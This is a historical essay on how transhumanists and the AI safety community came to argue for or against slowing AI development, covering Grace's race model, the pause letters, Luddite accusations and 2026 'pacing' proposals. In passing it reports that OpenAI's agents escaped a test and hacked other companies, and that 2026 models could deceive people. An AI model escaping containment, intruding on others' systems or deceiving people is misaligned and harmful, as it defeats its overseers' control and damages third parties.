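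Verdoux nevertheless remained a transhumanist. He reasoned that the transhumanist program would raise the chance of self-annihilation, but that the alternatives would almost certainly raise it more, because a ban would drive research underground to unsupervised amateurs. He called this position "rational capitulationism". His comparison of the risks is the weak part of the argument. He borrowed an analogy with the prohibition of alcohol, but anyone can brew beer at home, while nobody has built an assembler. Amateurs without money or equipment might be more careless than a professional laboratory but take a century longer, and he did not estimate the size of either effect.

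Still, by 2009 a transhumanist could defend the Luddites in a transhumanist journal and agree with them that technology was the main threat to human survival, disagreeing only about the remedy.

### Strategy, politics or argument

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives the least flattering explanation of the turn to safety. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) describes it as "inoculation", in which people admit a project's faults early so that critics can do it less harm. On this account, transhumanists still wanted the same technologies but found that unbridled optimism had become a liability, so they presented themselves as the people who would keep the world safe. She treats Hughes's paper as an important strategy document and traces the effort into effective altruism, the movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible.

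She is right that Bostrom and Pearce wanted academic respectability, that Hughes recommended regulation as a way to win, and that the goals stayed much the same. But Hughes was writing mainly about safe and affordable medicine, and his paper came out nearly a year after Bostrom had presented existential risks at Foresight. In 1986 Drexler had described how the biosphere could be destroyed, which damaged his reputation among scientists. Bostrom also ranked the shutdown of our simulation above engineered plagues and proposed preemptive war, which someone trying to look respectable would be unlikely to do.

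The history Apolline Taillandier wrote with Duncan Bell puts more weight on changing political visions, from the Extropians' libertarianism to the association's broader politics. A libertarian thinks first of the individual who wants to take a risk. Someone who thinks about humanity as a whole, including its descendants, will notice risks that no individual can accept on everyone's behalf, and will look for institutions to control them. The 2009 declaration, which refers to solidarity and future generations, fits this account well. But Yudkowsky became much more worried about AI between 1999 and 2008 while keeping most of his old opinions about regulators, which the account doesn't explain well.

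The participants mostly say that arguments changed their minds. Yudkowsky credited a debate about nanotechnological weapons. Bostrom gave a more ordinary reason in a postscript of September 2001. He explained that when he first wrote his essay, the main task had been to make people aware of what might be coming, and that he turned to the obstacles and downsides as awareness grew. He added that many people found transhumanism frightening and that a significant part of their fear was legitimate. He may have been learning from his critics as a philosopher, finding out what worried his audience as an organizer, or quite possibly both.

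The explanations predict different things. If safety was mainly a strategy, people should have sounded more worried in public than among friends. The surviving record suggests otherwise, since Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival in a post to fellow Extropians, who needed no reassurance. If politics drove the change, individuals should have left libertarianism before they began to worry, and those who stayed libertarian should have worried less. If arguments drove it, people should have changed their views soon after meeting a particular argument, and should sometimes have accepted conclusions that hurt their own plans. Freitas fits that last prediction because he asked for a moratorium in his own field. Bostrom fit it only partly in 2002, when he accepted coercive limits on nanotechnology but still wanted superintelligence soon.

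These few writers probably became alarmed mainly because of the arguments, since most of them were alarmed before they stood to gain from it. Their organizations' decisions about what to print may have had more to do with respectability and politics. Private letters from around 2000 would help to settle why the writers became alarmed. The most useful evidence about the organizations would be the drafts of the declaration and the minutes of the March 2009 board meeting, which might show who wanted the reference to technophobia removed, and why.

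## AI safety's reluctance to ask for a slowdown, 2010 to 2026

In 2010 the Singularity Institute thought the worldwide restrictions Bill Joy wanted would be too hard to enforce, and it continued working on Friendly AI. Most people in AI safety did much the same for the next twelve years. They studied how to make a superhuman AI safe, and many tried not to speed AI up, but they seldom asked anyone to build it more slowly. This reluctance was strange for people who thought AI might kill everyone. It is also a good test of what they had inherited from earlier futurists, because the Extropians, Drexler and the young Yudkowsky disagreed about a great deal but all argued against bans.

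### Why nobody fought the AI companies

When Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular in AI safety, wrote about the subject, readers most often asked why the field did not try to slow AI progress. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander (2022) compared the field to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace were two branches whose members went to the same parties. He wrote that two of the largest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more powerful.

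Safety advocates had also helped found the companies. Shane Legg of DeepMind had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had talked of pausing to study the systems once superintelligence was close. Safety researchers who left OpenAI had started Anthropic. Most of a $580 million investment in the company came from effective altruists and from rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays.

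Alexander's main argument against a campaign was that it would slow down the wrong companies. Shaming works best on people who can feel shame, and in 2022 he thought those people were at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook or Salesforce, would take the lead. He described the choice as superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or, if American law held back American companies, from China in 2048. He said he had made the dates up, and that thirty extra years instead of four might bring a revolution in safety research. He gave this admission too little weight, because his argument depends on whether the extra preparation is worth a worse winner, and he had no estimate of how much extra preparation there would be.

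He thought regulation could work, and cited as precedents the European rules on modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power that had effectively stopped both industries. An Extropian would have condemned them. He imagined a law that would let only three big companies research human-level AI, and make them do it very slowly. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he was prepared to "swallow my pride". China bothered him more, since American law does not apply there and an agreement sounded really hard. When he said this to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than making a superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

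The companies also helped safety researchers by paying for safety teams and giving them the newest models to study, and most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly. Alexander warned that if safety people declared war on AI research, those researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He found the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

In this account, only the dislike of regulation is recognizably Extropian, and Alexander was willing to set it aside. Someone unfamiliar with transhumanism could make all the other arguments. But people who have friends at the AI labs, or hope to work there, will find those arguments easy to believe, and Alexander's history explains how so many safety people came to be in that position.

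### Grace's collection of reasons

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, spent months collecting the reasons people gave her for not trying to slow AI down. She published them with her replies in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay opens with a caricature of AI safety people who set out to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness. After a decade and a half they give up, and when someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they answer that it would be delusional to try to coordinate so many people.

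Some of the reasons Grace listed come directly from the older outlook. People who expected AI to bring very long lives did not want to die "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". This applies the argument against delay to one's own life, and Grace put it among the motives that people would be less willing to defend in public. She answered that AI built for narrow medical uses might lengthen lives without the danger, though she knew that others disagreed.

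Some people who loved what technology had done for humanity found it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". Grace replied that a good vision of the future leaves out the bad technologies, and that refusing a machine likely to destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. She was writing for readers who already thought the machine was that dangerous, and the reply works only on them.

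Greg Burch's old belief that people can channel technology but not dam it also resurfaced. Grace answered with a list of valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics had slowed, including nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified food. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in many countries leave human cloning alone without any explicit agreement to do so. Even when nobody objects to a technology, the economic incentive to develop it can be weak. Fleming noticed what mold did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that people can hold a technology back for decades. The vaccine case also shows the harm that delay can do, and Max More would have used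 it to argue against restraint.

In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead still thought, much as Bostrom had in 2002, that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce the world's total exposure to extreme risks. By 2022 this argument for speed had nearly died out, and Grace had not heard it for some time.

Distrust of regulators could come from libertarian politics, but it did not have to. Grace heard the objection that regulators would write bad rules because they did not understand AI, which is a doubt about their competence. She answered that slowing something down takes little understanding, since there are many more ways to break a thing than to make it work. That is plausible for a whole field, but a clumsy rule could also slow the careful companies more than the careless ones, as Alexander worried.

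The other reasons Grace listed for this reluctance did not depend on a person's feelings about technology. Yudkowsky had given the bleakest one earlier in 2022, when he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later, because the chips were everywhere and the methods kept improving. Grace thought even one more year was worth having, because some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful in that time, and because opinion can change quickly, as it did when the coronavirus spread in February 2020.

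She answered the race argument with a small game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a chance p that the AI destroys everything, which costs both players ten units. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. The first player can then expect:

| First player's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
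|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Grace worked through the case of a 50 percent chance of destruction, where building alone is worth −1 and each player does best to copy the other. By the same formulas, building is always the better choice if the chance is below 45 percent, so the players really are in an arms race, and it is never the better choice above 90 percent. Anywhere between those thresholds, each player does best to copy the other, as in Grace's case, so two players who could check on each other would have no reason to build.

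Grace stressed that the numbers were invented, and one of them favors racing by making extinction no worse for a player than losing. If extinction were ten times as bad, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 percent, while the upper limit would stay at 90 percent. In a survey she cited, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, which is around that lower limit. In this version, the remaining difficulty with China is whether each side can verify what the other is doing, a point Drexler had already reached in 1986.

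She also built a more elaborate model in which the players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one run, an unsafe AI had only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival put no effort into safety, and one player's safety research was half as effective for the other. The first player still did best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because a half-safe AI built by the rival was better than an unsafe one of its own.

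People in AI safety were also afraid of losing their friends in the laboratories. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes expected a push for regulation to fail, and to make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Others had been pained to think of themselves as Luddites, but Byrnes was worried about reputation among people whose help he needed. Grace objected to treating a call for caution as a betrayal, arguing that many AI researchers shared the fear of AI's dangers and that none of them had a right to endanger everyone. Grace added that, in any case, people outside AI safety could ask for a slowdown.

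Grace did not really reject one reason to hold off on a slowdown. Safety research may be far more productive when researchers can work on systems close to the dangerous ones, in which case people should save whatever delay they can get for later. She thought this could go either way.

She could not tell how common each motive was, and warned that she had only "a one-person window" on a large community. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, is more direct about what safety researchers inherited from futurism. It argues that they shared a long-term goal, a technological utopia, with the people building AI. Both groups thought the best tool for reaching it was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to give the AI human values. Most environmentalists want to replace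 fossil fuels or use less energy, but the paper compares safety researchers to the minority who want to scrub the sulfur out of coal. The writer hoped for an equivalent of the people who work on wind and nuclear power, who would pursue long lives and abundant energy without assuming that AGI had to come first.

If this is right, people had inherited a goal that discouraged them from thinking hard about a future without AGI. That explains the silence better than Alexander's politics do, but not why it ended three months after Grace's essay.

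### From a six-month pause to a shutdown

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre 2024) counted more than 30,000 signatures a year later. The *FLI open letter* also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm. It noted, as Grace had, that society had paused other technologies. It said humanity could "enjoy a flourishing future with AI", beginning with an "AI summer" in which people benefited from the systems they already had.

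Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he answered it in *Time* with *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. To enforce it, he wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange". In 2000 he had planned to keep AI research going even if a government restricted it.

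The change looks less sudden beside what he had written in 2022. He had argued that restraint by a few companies, or even by every powerful actor, would only postpone the disaster unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere on Earth. On that view, a six-month pause would not prevent the disaster, and only a complete stop could. In 2023 he came to think a complete stop was worth requesting.

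Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had directed a good deal of money to AI safety, moved less far. He wrote in *We're not ready* that October that he found most partial pauses hard to judge. But he thought an American ban on training beyond the current scale would be "probably a good thing", even without progress on international enforcement, if it lasted until someone could put a scientific limit on the risks. He thus directly rejected the race argument as Drexler made it. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about the dangers of AI, wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* years after the pause letter that he still considered it a mistake, as he had said at the time.

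In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran the former Singularity Institute, argued for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The next month the Future of Life Institute published another letter, calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition.

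Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had given up the old futurist hopes. In *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology from the shutdown he called for, if that did not complicate matters. Soares had stated his view in the title of a 2022 essay he wrote with a colleague, Rob Bensinger, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*.

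### Pacing without a pause

By 2026, AI developers were among those asking for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic discussed a pause but declined to call for one by a single company, which it thought would only change who led the field. According to Quartz (2026), its conditions were that several leading laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each be able to check that the others had stopped.

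In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They opened with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", then asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive.

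The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterward that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. This was a considerable change for Altman, whom Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called a leading proponent of acceleration.

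In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had changed his mind. He wrote that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have made good use of the time. He compared learning about dangerous AI from the models of that day to learning human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive people and attack computers, so researchers had a great deal to learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Grace had not rebutted the 2023 argument against slowing down, but in Amodei's view it no longer applied.

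Amodei's hopes for AI would have been familiar on the Extropian list. He thought it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Max More had based his case against delay on losses of that kind, but Amodei described his father's death and still asked for a slowdown.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve AI. One limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new leading model to help build the next. Anthropic would begin with 14 days. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters reporter took Anthropic's shorter wait as a sign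 of pressure from investors and rivals on the company, which had just sold shares to the public.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei calling this "very substantial" when the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. In Alexander's example, the careful company had been four years ahead of Facebook. A company with a lead of a few months can gain very little time by slowing down alone, which strengthens the case for an agreement over relying on a responsible leader.

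Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great. He also believed that people could build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The argument about authoritarian states is Drexler's and doesn't depend on enthusiasm for technology, while the argument about benefits openly expresses the older outlook. But both depend on his belief about safety, since neither the benefits nor a lead over China would matter much if AI killed the people who gained them.

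People who wanted a longer delay quickly calculated what the waiting period would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the trend between those two results continues, a one-year delay, the least Amodei had hoped for, would require a wait of about six months.

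Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrected the new speed from 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver had to stop the car. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, but was frustrated that Amodei always opened with AI's great potential and asserted, more than argued, that careful work would make the risks small.

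### One ideology or several

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, argued that the same set of beliefs drives both the race to build AGI and the warnings about it. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a program for spreading minds through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres traced these beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics. They would prefer companies to build systems with a narrow purpose that engineers can define and test.

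The acronym was already in circulation in 2023, when James Hughes, who had helped Bostrom reorganize the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh called it a conspiracy theory that lumped together movements with incompatible beliefs. In 2024, Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres had mistaken quarreling groups for a single movement and had taken philosophers' thought experiments out of context.

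Gebru and Torres are largely right about the goal. AI Impacts described the same shared utopia from the inside, and Soares, Amodei, the people who drafted the pause letter and the employees who signed in July 2026 have all affirmed some version of it. The groups also shared members from the start. The grouping isn't arbitrary, though Hughes and Brennan are right that the creeds differ.

The TESCREAL thesis is much worse at predicting what people did. If the ideology drove people to build AI, those who had held it longest should have been the last to call for a halt. Yudkowsky, who was posting to the Extropian mailing list as a teenager, asked for one of the most drastic halts. Amodei, who writes that he came to AI from biology in the hope of treating disease, asks for far less. They differ over how likely disaster is, and Amodei runs an AI company, but neither difference has much to do with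 the seven ideologies in the acronym. There is even a longtermist argument for waiting, since Bostrom calculated in 2003 that a small gain in safety would be worth an enormous delay.

Gebru and Torres could reply that Yudkowsky and Soares still hope for superintelligence eventually and only want to postpone it. That distinguishes them from people who think nobody should ever build it. But if the theory fits the people building AI and the people trying to shut them down equally well, it can't explain why the movement kept quiet for so long and then spoke up.

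The timing suggests that circumstances mattered more. The rivalry with China, the ties to the laboratories and the hope of living to see utopia all remained in March 2023, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the danger look closer, and a request to slow down finally had a large audience. Practical obstacles do not easily explain the near-taboo that Grace noticed on the whole subject, since people who reject an idea because of China usually discuss it first. The near-taboo may have been a legacy of the Extropians. Grace suspected that it came at least partly from a fear of seeming uncooperative.

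## The Luddite label turned on AI safety, 2015 to 2026

Safety researchers who feared being called Luddites had good reason. A Washington think tank had already given a "Luddite" award to people who warned about AI, at a time when hardly anyone in the field was asking for a slowdown.

### The Luddite Award

On 21 December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award. ITIF (2015) described neo-Luddites as people who wanted a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change", and recommended "faith in the future" instead. The nominees included states that limited license-plate readers, the paper industry, the Center for Food Safety, whose founder, Andrew Kimbrell, was an old opponent of the Extropians and had been president of the Turning Point Project, and "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. According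 to The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015), the foundation's example of this alarm was *Superintelligence*, a book by Nick Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

The alarmists won with 27 percent of a public vote. In the announcement (ITIF, 2016), ITIF president Robert Atkinson said that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were of course not Luddites personally, but that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. He was therefore objecting to the effect of the warnings on the public and legislators, regardless of the intentions behind them.

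Atkinson thought the warnings could cut off funding for AI research, except for research on controlling AI. In 2000 a critic on the Extropian list had made a similar complaint, that Robert Freitas's paper on gray goo would attract attention and lead to a ban. Atkinson's concern with research budgets was new, and there is no documented link between his foundation and the Extropians. The foundation did resemble what Pro-Act had hoped to become, though unlike Pro-Act it had a budget. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* says that a handful of technology companies provided most of that budget.

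Atkinson also said, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away. Ten and a half years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked other companies. Events also went against the prediction about money. Russell and Tegmark (2015) pointed out in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that investment in AI had grown while the debate about its dangers intensified, and that a large share of OpenAI's first billion dollars came from one of the alleged Luddites.

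Stuart Russell is a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. They wrote that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". They said their goal was "not to slow down AI research". That was true in 2015, but in 2023 Tegmark's institute published the letter asking for a six-month pause, and Russell signed it. Futurists had used "Luddite" broadly, for anyone who wants a technology slowed. Atkinson's accusation was false in that sense when he made it, but the 2023 letter made it accurate.

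In another reply, which did not depend on their plans, they compared AI researchers who opposed autonomous weapons to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without hurting their own fields. They called those bans successful, which overstates the success of the biological weapons ban, given the Soviet program. ACM Ubiquity conceded that some alarms, such as those over vaccines, were bogus, but argued that an honest critic would point out the errors without name-calling. It asked whether supporters of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, were Luddites too.

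Some AI researchers made the same accusation. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, compared the fears of Musk and Hawking to those of weavers throwing their shoes into looms. Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the accusation was like calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting control of the fission reaction.

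### Accelerate or die

The next accusers did want AI to advance faster, and said so as a matter of principle. In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded the computing company Extropic.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from that July, bases the movement on thermodynamics. It argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that life is one result. Intelligence helps life find more energy, and capitalism is another kind of intelligence that moves resources toward whoever uses them well. It also cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. It argues that regulation reduces variance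 and that no regulator understands a chaotic economy well enough to steer it, so people should let the market determine what a new technology is good for and try to speed up the process.

A physical account of what tends to happen does not establish what people should want. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe would prefer to recycle her nutrients. Fisher's theorem describes a population in which the less fit die out and the others survive, so appealing to it gives no reassurance about an experiment whose failure would kill everyone.

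The case against planners resembles the principle of "spontaneous order" that Max More adopted in the 1990s. The indifference to whether minds are biological also has precedents on the Extropian list, where some members did not mind if robots replaced people. But the *Notes* credit the philosopher Nick Land, never mention the Extropians, and criticize transhumanism as too attached to the human form. More and his co-founder had meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, whereas supporters of e/acc want civilization to produce more entropy. The best evidence of a connection came later, from Giulio Prisco, who became a "card-carrying extropian" in the 1990s. He wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that the new movement gave him "similar vibes" and was really about everything the old mailing list used to discuss. This shows that an old member felt a kinship,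 but it doesn't establish that Verdon got his ideas from the list. The name of Verdon's company does suggest that he at least knew the word "extropy".

The Independent reported that supporters danced under a banner reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE" at a November 2023 party that Extropic co-sponsored. In early 2001, someone had proposed the slogan "Luddites = Death" to the Extropians.

By then the movement had a rich ally in Marc Andreessen, who runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) wrote that material progress had continued for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites", though he did not apply the word "Luddites" directly to AI safety. He put "existential risk", the term Bostrom had defined in 2002, first in a list of names for a "mass demoralization campaign" that he said had lasted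 six decades. The list also includes the precautionary principle, sustainability, tech ethics and "the limits of growth". He added that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's best-known passage, in which he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". More, Robert Bradbury and Michael Lorrey had argued just as strongly two decades earlier that delaying technology kills people. Harvey Newstrom replied to Lorrey that failing to save someone with a cure nobody has invented is different from killing him, and this reply works equally well against Andreessen.

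The tradeoff between delay and extinction risk has not changed much either. Even if AI could prevent every death, a one-year delay would be expected to save at least as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one percentage point. Andreessen's examples of preventable deaths were those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in wartime. Much of the AI that might help prevent these is far short of superhuman, and a halt to training the largest models would not affect it.

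Extropians such as More had taken runaway AI seriously, but Andreessen treated worry about it only as a symptom of demoralization. Andreessen also invested in the industry he was defending, while More could barely afford to bring a speaker to his conference.

Andreessen's named "patron saints" include Ray Kurzweil, Julian Simon, Kevin Kelly and Beff Jezos, but not More or Drexler. Stewart Brand is also on the list, although he had praised Joy in 2000. The Extropians also read or argued with these writers, so Andreessen probably drew on the same sources rather than taking his ideas directly from the Extropians. His list of enemies includes the expert "playing God with everyone else's lives". According to Fortune (2023), that entry would amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley. Jerry Mander had made the same complaint about technologists.

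### More holds his ground

Max More responded to the alarm about AI in the first half of 2023 with an essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". David Wood, a British futurist who shares most of More's hopes, criticized it that June. *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023) reproduces a list of eight conditions, which More took from another writer, that supposedly must all hold before AI can cause a catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive.

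Multiplying eight probabilities usually gives a small number. If each is 50 percent, the product is 0.4 percent, but if each is 90 percent, it is 43 percent, so the result mostly reflects how confident a person was to begin with. The conditions are not independent, since an AI that improves itself and deceives people is more likely to be uncontrollable. Some are also unnecessary, since several AIs could do the damage as well as a single one could.

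Wood objected that disaster could come by many routes, such as hacking, design flaws or unforeseen interactions between AIs, and that the chances add up. Ten independent routes with a 0.4 percent chance each would bring the total to about 4 percent.

More replied in a comment three days later and conceded part of this. He wrote that he had been "uneasy" about multiplying and had ended up presenting his list as a set of obstacles to one particular scenario. He agreed that adding made a lot of sense across the full range of AI risks.

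He kept his position on regulation. He denied wanting AI as fast as possible, and pointed out that the measures he recommended, mainly liability, product recalls, contract law and insurance, would slow development compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central department of AI because he thought the incentives of such agencies nearly always produce harmful rules, and he cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the classic example. This was his proactionary principle applied to AI, and it had the same gap as before, since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Wood proposed letting people learn by trial and error where failure means "harm", and regulating differently where it means "ruin".

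More's opinions have changed little. In April 2024 he was still writing in his newsletter against *The Limits to Growth*, which he had answered in his principles of 1996. In January 2026 Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reported that More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg had met online with Yudkowsky to debate the future of AI, 25 years after all four had been regulars on the same list.

### Nuclear power, the accusers' best evidence

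Andreessen and More both cited nuclear power, their strongest example. Andreessen called the failure to build it perhaps "the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He recalled that in 1973 Richard Nixon wanted 1,000 plants by 2000. The United States ended up with about a hundred and burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. The ban that held up strep A vaccines for three decades is a similar case. People blame regulators for accidents but seldom for the loss of lives a technology might have saved, so there is reason to expect regulators to err toward delay.

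Russell drew the opposite lesson in his 2019 article. He argued that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima cut short the benefits of nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl. In his view, people who warn about failures are therefore protecting the benefits, because "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits".

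Neither account is complete. Accidents cannot explain everything, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, largely because of rising costs and weak demand. Andreessen's statement that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent" civilian nuclear power is doubtful, because historians usually trace the principle to West German clean-air policy. He and Russell could also each be right about different countries.

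The more important difference is what people can undo. Andreessen wrote that we can build the missing reactors "now, anytime we decide we want to". The lives lost to coal smoke are gone, but the technology is still available, so in Bostrom's terms the delay was a setback, while extinction would be a permanent loss. The accusers' best reply is that a temporary halt to AI might last as long as the fifty-year nuclear slump. That is a good argument for writing an end date or a clear safety test into any halt, but it counts against halting at all only if the danger is small.

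### A Luddite Antichrist

In September and October 2025 the investor Peter Thiel gave four off-the-record lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Recordings reached *The Washington Post*, and The Week's *Religion* summarizes the newspaper's account by Nitasha Tiku. In the opening lecture on 15 September, according to the agency report in SpaceDaily, Thiel called the Antichrist of this century "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and said, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, according to Reason (2025), he also named Bostrom and said that such people "argue for world government to stop science".

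*EA as Antichrist*, a neutral summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the reasoning as follows. The Antichrist will promise peace and safety but deliver a stagnant global state, and AI is the only promising way out of stagnation. A movement to restrain AI for the sake of safety would therefore help build that tyranny.

Apart from the theology, Thiel's scenario is nearly the "crunch" that Bostrom described in 2002 and thought much less likely than a sudden disaster. Thiel treated it as the central danger and Bostrom as one of its agents. In this case the link to the earlier circles is documented. Thiel had funded Yudkowsky, as Gizmodo pointed out in its headline.

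The charge has some basis. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt backed by government force, and in 2002 Bostrom was ready to support attacking a country that refused controls on nanotechnology. A body with the power to inspect every large computing facility could abuse that power. But neither man wants to stop all science. Yudkowsky considered exempting AI trained on biology, and Bostrom's case for safety rests on the value of the future technology that extinction would prevent.

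How much tyranny a halt would require depends on what inspectors have to look for. Drexler worried in 1986 that AI software has no physical size. By the 2020s, companies were training the leading models in enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, so a treaty could begin by covering a few hundred buildings. But Thiel's fear becomes more plausible as chips and methods improve, because smaller machines will be enough and inspectors would have to search more and more places unless the treaty also limited that progress.

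Thiel also complained in the lectures that tax treaties and financial surveillance had made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional Christian belief.

### Regulatory capture

In December 2026, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the pacing plan that Dario Amodei published in November "regulatory capture". Strictly, the phrase means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but critics also use it for rules that big companies ask for because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

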